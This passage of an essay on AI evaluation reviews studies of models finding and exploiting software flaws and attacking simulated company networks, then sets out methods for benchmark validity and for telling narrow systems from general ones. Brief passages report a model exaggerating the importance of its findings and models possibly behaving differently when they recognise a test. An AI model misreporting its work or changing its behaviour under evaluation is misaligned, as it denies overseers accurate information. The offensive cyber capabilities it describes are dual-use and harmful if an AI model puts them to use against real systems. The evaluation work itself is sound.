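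Fort also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Several gave plausible plans, but none of the models suggested the method Mythos Preview had used to get round the main obstacle, and Fort didn't test whether the plans would work. He says the experiment doesn't show that these models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

### Putting the search back

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) objects that AISLE's test showed models a specific piece of code and asked about it, which is far easier than searching a whole codebase. Semgrep, which also sells software for finding flaws, gave five models the entire file that contained each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, and each tried eight times per file.

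None of the 80 attempts was fully correct. The results were much better when Semgrep supplied only the flawed function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw every time. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 gave the full explanation once and most of it in its other seven attempts, while Gemini missed the flaw all eight times.

Semgrep's experiment shows that isolating the code helps a lot. It doesn't establish how far ahead Mythos Preview was, because Semgrep didn't test that model and Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw only after about a thousand runs across many files. At the usual 5% significance level, eight failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 31% per attempt. A model with a 5% chance per attempt would probably fail all eight times, yet very likely succeed at least once in a hundred attempts.

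Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports much better results for one of the same models. Vidoc, another company with a product to sell, had the model divide each file into sections and then assigned each section to a separate agent, which could consult the rest of the codebase. Opus 4.6 found both the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in all three runs. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs but never found the OpenBSD flaw. Both models also found a flaw in the cryptography library Botan every time, but they had only partial success with flaws in the video software FFmpeg and the security library wolfSSL.

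Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. Dividing the file probably made much of the difference, though the prompts and tools differed too. Vidoc still chose the right file for the model, which removes a large part of the search. It doesn't report how many false alarms accompanied the correct findings, and it didn't try to reproduce Anthropic's exploit.

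### Why false alarms matter

A model can flag every flaw by calling all code vulnerable. In Fort's repeated runs, the models flagged the flawed FreeBSD function all 20 times they were given it, but they also flagged the repaired version 13 out of 19 times.

Suppose a model with these rates scans 100,000 functions, of which one in a thousand is flawed. It would raise the alarm for all 100 flawed functions and for 13/19, or 68%, of the 99,900 sound ones, which is about 68,350 false alarms. The share of alarms that were real would be

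100 / (100 + 68,350) ≈ 0.15%

An alarm would raise the chance that a function was flawed only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 685. Even if every flaw set off an alarm, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real.

The repaired function is an unusually hard test because it looks almost the same as the flawed one, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably much lower. GPT-OSS-120b has the table's only perfect score for repaired code, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since three correct answers in three runs rule out only rates above 63%.

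Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that has a cheap model review each alarm several times to try to reduce the problem. Given the whole FreeBSD file, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. Given the repaired file, they correctly didn't report it in 17 of 18 runs. At these rates, if one file in a thousand were flawed, about 1.3% of alarms would be real. That is nearly nine times the share in the first calculation, but the rates count only alarms about this particular flaw.

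AISLE then ran the scanner on the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of alarms remained after the reviews. The team ranked them and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of other AI tools. Some were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer publicly confirmed one. The scans and tests together cost less than $100. Cheap models can therefore run a useful search, provided that people or other tools sort the results.

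The most effective way to sort them is to run the code. Suppose a check confirms half of the real flaws and wrongly confirms a flaw in one of every 10,000 sound functions. In the same 100,000 functions, it would report 50 real flaws and about 10 false ones, so about 83% of its reports would be correct. Such checks already exist for errors in how a program uses memory. Carlini and colleagues reported that they had found no false positives among the FFmpeg flaws they tested this way.

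Flaws such as a login page that admits the wrong person are harder to confirm because they don't cause a crash. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW rated Mythos Preview "extremely powerful for source code audits" but less so at validating exploits, and that the model sometimes exaggerated the practical importance of its findings. Security companies got the best results when experienced researchers checked the output.

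A later test suggests that even recognition varies greatly with the type of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on flaws that let one user of a web application reach another user's data. Human reviewers had identified 144 such flaws in four codebases, and Mythos found 20 of them (14%). Of the flaws Mythos reported, 80% were real, but 14 of the 16 other models and settings found more, including Claude Opus 5, which found 38%.

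The comparison isn't quite fair, because Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep used a different method to match its answers. Changing the scaffold alone changed GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by a factor of 6.5. So the test is weak evidence that Mythos is a worse model than the others, but it is a good reason not to assume that a system that finds 27-year-old memory errors will also find common web flaws, since ability can be uneven even within a single profession.

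### From a flaw to a working attack

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested exploitation separately from search. It gave nine models 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The models received a description of each flaw and the repair that had fixed it, so they didn't need to find the flaws themselves. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 turns of thinking and using a tool.

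ExploitBench divides progress into 16 capabilities in five tiers, and a program checks each one. The sandbox in the table is a barrier that keeps a flaw in V8 from spreading to the rest of the browser's memory. The numbers show how many of the 41 flaws each model took to a given point in at least one attempt:

| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Gained control outside the sandbox | Ran code of its choice |
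|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test that counted only whether a model reached the flawed code would have made all five models look equal. GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw when it used OpenAI's coding tool, so scaffolding explains a small part of the gap.

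According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic ran all the Claude models, including Mythos Preview, and gave the results and full records to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. This is less independent than a test run entirely by outsiders, but much better evidence than a company's unverified claims. With extra prompts that urged the models to keep going or wrap up, Mythos Preview succeeded on 16 flaws, and the two versions together covered 21.

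The flaws were already public, so a model might have remembered someone else's exploit, but at least one success is hard to explain that way. Mythos Preview carried out a plan of attack using a technique on which Lee knew of no public information. Lee had privately discussed the same plan with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

The results also provide some evidence of agency. A successful attempt usually took between 110 and 200 turns, and the model had to build each partial result before using it in the next step. But the goal was fixed and a program reported progress on request, so the test required less agency than most jobs. Success also fell short of a complete attack, because it gave control of roughly one browser tab and an attacker would usually need further flaws to take over the whole computer.

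A broader test, ExploitGym, set tasks based on 898 known vulnerabilities in V8, Linux and other software. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran both models, and some of the usual defences were off. Mythos Preview succeeded at about ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6, but still failed at more than four-fifths of them.

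### A simulated attack on a network

Real attackers often have to combine many small successes. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a test of this by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The test uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

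Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version from later in its development) finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and that GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint was also the first to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

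Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a difference as large as 3 against 6 would occur about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely.

Small gains in reliability can also make a large difference over 32 steps. If every step were equally hard, a model with a 96.3% chance of getting past each one would finish 30% of the time, while one with a 98.4% chance would finish 60%. Noticing and correcting mistakes may therefore matter as much as special knowledge of hacking, and AISI's results don't separate the two. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

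Results also depend on the token limit, which AISI set at 100 million per attempt. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven earlier models, found that results kept improving as the models used more computing, with no sign of levelling off. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 have since come close to completing all 32 steps, presumably on average.

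These networks were much easier targets than those of a well-run company. They had no active defenders and lacked much of the usual security software, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the models access to the networks and told them to attack. It concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has gained access, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

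### What each stage supports

| Stage | Who can do it | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Cheap models with a good scaffold, for simple flaws | Mostly the quality of the scaffold |
| Recognition | Nearly all tested models for simple flaws in isolated code, and few for subtle ones | Some difficulty, but little generality or agency |
| Confirmation | Many models, if running the code can reveal the flaw | Some agency, if the model designs its own tests |
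| Exploitation of well-protected software | Only the strongest models | Difficulty and danger, and some agency |
| Attack on an undefended network | Only the strongest models | Agency, and danger to poorly protected organisations |
| Attack on a defended network | Not shown by these tests | Nothing yet |

Generality has the weakest support of the four properties. A model that can do all the stages has a range of skills, but all of them involve computers, so a system that was unreliable at everything else could still produce every result in the table. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests.

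The evidence of danger is much stronger and doesn't depend on generality. A criminal who already has access to a small company's network could benefit from a model that completes the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, especially if failed attempts have few consequences for him. For well-defended targets, we need different evidence, such as the tests behind OpenAI's Critical threshold. The unauthorised break-ins of 2026 show that agents can sometimes get into real systems, but they weren't tests of how often agents succeed.

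Other models may soon have the abilities that only the strongest models have now. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks, so it was still well behind Mythos Preview. If an open-weight model does catch up with Mythos Preview, its developer won't be able to withdraw it or monitor how people use it.

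## How to design an evaluation that tells narrow from general

ExploitBench could measure skill at exploiting flaws separately from skill at finding them because its designers gave every model the flaw in advance. Someone who wants to know whether a system is narrow or general has to plan in the same way, and choose tests on which the two kinds of system would get different results. Such an evaluation has six steps:

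1. State the claim and the range of tasks it covers. Otherwise it is easy to stretch the claim after a good result.
2. Choose tasks on which a narrow system and a general one would probably get different results. Otherwise a high score fits both.
3. Use tasks the system hasn't seen, including some from fields in which nobody trained it. Otherwise the score may measure memory or practice.
4. Vary the help the system gets, which includes hints, the scaffold, human direction and computing. Otherwise the system may get credit for other people's work.
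5. Repeat the runs. Otherwise one lucky or unlucky attempt may decide the result.
6. Report the failures and the costs. Otherwise three successes in a thousand attempts look the same as three in three.

### Stating the claim

A restaurant that hires a cook because he once made an excellent omelette is assuming that he is also good with fish and can work quickly on a busy Saturday. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express the general point as

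M ∧ A → I

where M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the conclusion. They adapt a routine from educational testing: define the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against each of them, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. If nobody has seen the cook prepare fish, the restaurant can ask him to prepare some, or hire him only for breakfasts.

The most modest conclusion from a test score is that the system would do about as well on more questions from the same source. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this follows if the developers haven't trained the system on the questions, each question is drawn independently from that source, and there are enough questions. The claim that the system can do mathematical research is much harder to support, because someone also has to argue that the questions are a fair sample of such research.

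*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The review stops at 2024 and excludes tests that companies published without peer review, so it may not describe how developers evaluate current models.

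Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with the AIME, a school mathematics contest. Pupils can't use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score would therefore be a poor guide to its results on similar problems with larger numbers. The AIME is a good contest for pupils, but anyone making a broader claim about a model has to add other problems.

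### Choosing tasks that separate the hypotheses

Before running a test, the evaluator should write down how often they expect a narrow system and a general one to pass it, since the likelihood ratio depends on those two numbers. If the narrow system is excellent at mathematics and code, a harder theorem may barely distinguish it from a general one. A better task might be to settle a dispute between a builder and a tile supplier who blame each other for a delay. The system would have to read their emails, work out who promised what, and propose a settlement that both might accept.

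The evaluator also needs to know whether tests with different names measure different things. Psychologists use two kinds of evidence for this. Convergent evidence shows that a test's scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability. Discriminant evidence shows that they correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities. A new bathroom scale that ranked a family by height instead of weight would fail on both counts, because its ranking would match a tape measure's better than the old scale's.

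Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for both kinds of evidence by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Among those they kept, OR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, ranked the models much as other tests of excessive refusal did. This is convergent evidence. There was also discriminant evidence, since OR-Bench's rankings were much more weakly related to those from tests of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension.

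BBQ, a test of social bias, did worse. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ accuracy by improving its reasoning, without making it any less biased.

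Tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning also ranked the models in much the same order. An evaluator who gives a system one test of each kind may therefore learn little more than from either test alone. This doesn't prove that knowledge and reasoning are one ability, because Desai and colleagues didn't control for the models' overall ability.

The format of a test can matter more than its subject. Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks into multiple choice, free answers that a program matches to a key, and free answers that a language model grades. Benchmarks with the same format tended to rank models alike, and sharing a format predicted this about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. If a system does well on multiple-choice tests of mathematics, law and medicine, it may just be good at multiple choice. The evaluator should therefore test each subject in at least two formats.

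### Unseen tasks and faulty ones

A model that saw the test problems during training may score well without having the general skill they are meant to measure. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, cites a clear example from GPT-4, an older model. Narayanan and Kapoor gave it easy programming problems from the website Codeforces. It regularly solved problems added to the site before 5 September 2021 but none added after that date. Comparing results on old and new problems of equal difficulty is still a good check, provided that the evaluator knows when the training data ends.

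Roig's test, built for Kamiwaza AI, creates fresh versions of each task by changing the numbers, files and data. It has 19 templates with 30 versions of each, and most models took the full set eight times, giving 4,560 answers per model. A model can't pass such a test by remembering the answers, but it may still have been trained on thousands of similar spreadsheets. To test for generality, the evaluator needs some tasks from fields the model was never trained in. Outsiders rarely know which fields those are, so it is safer to invent one, such as the tax code of an imaginary country.

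The problems also have to be correct. In SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, a system tries to repair real faults in published software, and automatic checks are run on the repair. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the test's problems in training.

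These faults can badly distort the top scores. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the test, so a system that always wrote correct code might score only about 84%. A system that had memorized the original programmers' repairs would also pass the flawed checks, because those repairs satisfied them. Above 84%, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory instead of better programming. OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed, so the rest of the test probably has fewer flawed checks.

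Epoch AI found similar trouble in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. It released an update that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. If every error had meant a wrong answer in the key, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version. As part of the update, Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* in June 2026, which reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43.

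The best score on the hardest tier was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on the corrected version. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the difference. Even if 42% of the old tier had been impossible to get right, a system that scored 5% would have scored less than 9% on the sound problems.

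Who owns a test can also affect how much its scores can be trusted. Branford and Kraft (2026) report in *The Benchmark Trap* that OpenAI paid to have FrontierMath created, and that neither OpenAI nor Epoch disclosed this until after OpenAI had announced its o3 model. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but an evaluator who keeps some problems from every developer doesn't need to rely on such a promise.

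An easy way to find faulty tasks is to give the test to a system that obviously lacks the ability being tested. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found faulty tasks in seven of ten popular tests for AI agents. On one set of airline booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%. A score of 40% on that set would be almost no evidence that an agent can manage a booking.

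### Varying the help and stating the budget

A system's score includes whatever its helpers contributed. To separate the two, an evaluator can prepare several matched sets of problems and change one kind of help at a time. Here are invented results for four sets of 20 problems:

| | No hint | Hint about the approach |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary budget** | 3 solved | 12 solved |
| **Ten times the budget** | 5 solved | 14 solved |

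The hint adds nine solutions at either budget, whereas the extra computing adds only two, which could easily be chance. The system seems able to carry out a plan but rarely finds one itself. Someone who saw only the score of 14 out of 20 would probably assume it had found the plans too. The evaluator can vary the scaffold and the amount of human direction in the same way.

Results on Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set, a list of 68 open problems, show why a score is hard to interpret without its budget. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 (3%) within the fixed budget. Across all attempts it reportedly solved 5 (7%), at a cost of over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solution. The fixed-budget score can be compared with other models' results on the same budget, but the total across all attempts gives a better idea of what a determined user with plenty of money could achieve.

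A budget can also hide an ability or exaggerate one. If a rival model had solved 4 problems at a cost of $220,000, it would look twice as good as Astra, which solved 2, to someone who compared only the number solved. Carro and colleagues recommend that evaluators report the system's exact version, settings and tools, how they accessed it, and any limit on tokens or queries. For an open problem, evaluators should also report the number of attempts, the total cost, and every message in which a person influenced the work.

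### Repeating the runs

Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of its first 10 attempts. Its estimated success rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten attempts only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would be 21% to 40%.

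These limits assume that the attempts differ only by chance. Jo and Wilson point out that the usual models of human testing treat mistakes as random noise, while an AI system's mistakes often depend on the wording of the question or the settings. They write a score as

φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

where θ is the ability. The next three terms are the effects of the wording x, the settings h and the context c, and ε is random error. Asking the same question a hundred times averages out ε but leaves the other effects in place. If a model always misreads one phrase, all hundred answers may be wrong, even though it would answer a clearer version correctly. The evaluator should therefore write several natural versions of each question.

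Running one problem a hundred times also teaches an evaluator little about how the system does on other problems. An evaluator with 200 runs to use will usually learn more about generality from 50 problems with four runs each than from two problems with a hundred runs each. Four runs can still distinguish problems the system nearly always solves from those it solves occasionally.

### Ruling an ability out

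One genuine success shows that a system can do a task at least sometimes, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator used the wrong prompt or scaffold. In Semgrep's whole-file test, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 always missed the OpenBSD flaw, but it always found the flaw with Vidoc's scaffold.

Even under one fixed set of conditions, it takes many failures to show that success is rare. If the success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out rates of 1% or more by the conventional 5% standard, the evaluator needs

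0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It takes 299 attempts without a success to show, with 95% confidence, that a system's success rate is below 1%. The same number of attempts without a failure would show that its failure rate is below 1%.

Whether a success rate below 1% is reassuring depends on the threat model. At a rate of 0.5%, someone who could make a thousand attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. But if each attempt takes a week of computing, few people could afford a thousand.

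Testing the parts of a task separately can strengthen a claim that a system can't do the whole task. Suppose a system has to trigger a flaw before it can exploit it. If it rarely triggers one even with detailed instructions, a poor prompt is unlikely to explain its failure to exploit the flaw. The evaluator can also look at the system's best attempts. Bean and colleagues cite researchers who repeated their trials and found that a model's highest scores came from outputs it was unlikely to produce. The model could do the tasks, but a single run would usually have suggested that it couldn't. A model may also perform differently when it recognises a test, so its successes and failures may not carry over to ordinary use.

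### Rating tasks by what they demand

An evaluator can't test a system on every task, so it would be useful to predict how the system will do on new ones. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate the demands of tasks and the abilities of systems on the same scales. An evaluator can then predict whether a system will succeed at a new task by comparing the two ratings.

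They use 18 scales. Eleven describe abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding text and judging what other people think, and five describe knowledge of broad fields. The other two concern how unusual the task is and how long it would take a person. The method works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads a description of each scale with examples and rates every question, usually from 0 to 5. A puzzle about what someone wrongly believes might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for arithmetic.
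2. The system answers all the questions. Zhou and colleagues used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
3. For each scale, the researchers fit a curve that shows how success falls as the demand rises. They use only questions on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure is likely to be due to that scale.
4. The level at which the system would succeed half the time is its ability on that scale. The 18 abilities together form its profile.
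5. A statistical model learns how the demands affect the system's success, taking account of how easy each answer is to guess, and predicts its results on other questions.

For example, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. On a test made up mostly of level 5 questions, it would score below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Measuring abilities helps distinguish narrow systems from general ones, because two systems with the same average score can have very different ability profiles. A system that is excellent only at mathematics should have high abilities in logic, arithmetic and formal science, and low ones in areas such as social understanding.

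Demand ratings also show what a test measures. Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on nearly all the other scales, so a system could fail it for many reasons unrelated to logic.

To judge the predictions, the researchers used a measure called AUROC. Suppose we pick one question that the system answered correctly and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the probability that the method gave the first question the better chance of success. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1. The averages over 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones, were:

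| Questions to predict | Demand scales | A language model trained to predict from the text |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in fitting | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The demand scales lose less accuracy on unfamiliar questions, which suggests that they capture something more lasting than the style of a particular test. They also predict overall scores fairly well. On new benchmarks, predicted and actual success rates differed by about 4 percentage points on average.

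The method is still weakest for strong models on new tasks, which is where an evaluator would most like to use it. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and of benchmarks that cover every combination of demands. Their questions contain only text, and only about 300 could be used to measure social understanding. The models they tested are also much weaker than those of late 2026. A profile based on these questions would therefore be poor evidence about whether a current system can run a project for a week.

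A more basic objection is that the scales come largely from human psychology, so they may miss abilities that only machines have. Thousands of copies of a model can work on one problem and exchange messages, but no scale covers how well they do it. Levels that are natural for people can also be misleading for machines. *General Scales* gives a rule of thumb for the levels, which *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) ties to the share of the world's population that could answer a question:

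L = log_B(√B / p)

where p is that share and B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, the level rises by one each time the share falls to a tenth. A pocket calculator's twelve-digit multiplications would get a high level on such a scale.

Zhou and colleagues can reply that they adapted the human list, drawing also on research into animal minds and AI. They left out human measures such as working memory and processing speed, which are not very informative about machines. The *ADELE technical blog*, by members of the same team, argues that cognitive tasks have enough in common for a moderate number of abilities to cover them all, whether the solver is a human, an animal or a machine.

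The scales' predictions are better evidence for them than the theory is, because scales that missed most of what affects machines' results would not predict those results so well. But with an AUROC of 0.71, the scales could easily still be missing something. An evaluator can look for tasks on which a system does far better or worse than its profile predicts. If those tasks have something in common, such as long strings of digits or work that many copies of the system can do at once, the scales need an addition.

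### A worked example

Suppose a company announces that its new system has solved 8 of 10 research-level mathematics problems and can now "do the work of a research department". An evaluator replaces the quoted claim with one that a test could refute: the system can do, without help and on a stated budget, most of the jobs that a competent graduate could do at a computer in a week, in any common field of office work. The rival hypothesis is that the system is excellent at mathematics and code but unreliable at other work.

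The evaluator first checks how many problems the company tried before it reported solving 8 out of 10. If it tried only those ten, the 95% interval for the success rate is 44% to 97%. If it tried 50 and published the ten that went best, the system may have solved only 8 of 50, or 16%. Suppose the records show that it tried only ten. Before the announcement, the evaluator thought the system was 20% likely to be general. A narrow system of this kind would often do as well in mathematics as a general one, so the result multiplies the odds that the system is general by perhaps 1.5, which raises the probability to about 27%.

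The evaluator then plans five more tests and sets a passing mark of 60% for each. All the probabilities below are invented, and the evaluator has to write them down before the system starts:

| Next test | Chance a narrow system passes | Chance a general system passes | Effect of a pass on the odds | Effect of a fail on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 new mathematics problems, with no hints | 90% | 90% | none | none |
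| 20 unpublished contract and tax cases, which experts grade without knowing who wrote the answers | 20% | 80% | × 4 | × 0.25 |
| 20 questions on an invented tax code, with a 200-page manual | 30% | 80% | × 2.7 | × 0.29 |
| 20 vague requests from clients who can answer questions | 10% | 70% | × 7 | × 0.33 |
| 10 week-long projects in which the obvious plan fails halfway | 10% | 60% | × 6 | × 0.44 |

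The mathematics test checks the original result, though it can't separate the two hypotheses. If the system solves only 3 of the 20 new problems, the interval for its success rate is 3% to 38%, which doesn't overlap the original 44% to 97%. The evaluator would then suspect that the system had seen the first ten problems or had received help with them. The probability that the system is general would return to 20% or lower, and even its excellence at mathematics would be in doubt.

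Suppose instead that the system passes. If it also passes the other four tests, the probability that it is general rises from 27% to over 99%. If it fails all four, the probability falls to about 0.4%, and the evaluator can recommend it for mathematics and little else. Both figures are too extreme because the calculation treats the tests as independent. A system that copes with vague requests is probably also better than average at long projects, so passing both tests is weaker evidence than multiplying the odds by 7 and then by 6 implies.

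A mixed result may be more likely. If the system passes the contract cases and the invented tax code but fails the vague requests and the long projects, the probability is 37%. This result is still informative because the pattern fits neither hypothesis well. The system seems to be good at set problems in several fields but poor at work that requires agency. The evaluator should replace the original claim with a narrower one, that the system can do well-specified office work if a person defines the task and checks the plan.

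If the system fails only the contract and tax cases, the probability is still about 91%. It has learned an invented tax code from a manual, so it may be failing only because it doesn't know the real law. The evaluator can give it the relevant statutes and a new set of cases. If it then passes, it lacked knowledge that a user can supply. If it fails again, the evaluator should read its answers, because the system may be misjudging what the parties to a contract intended, which more statutes wouldn't fix.
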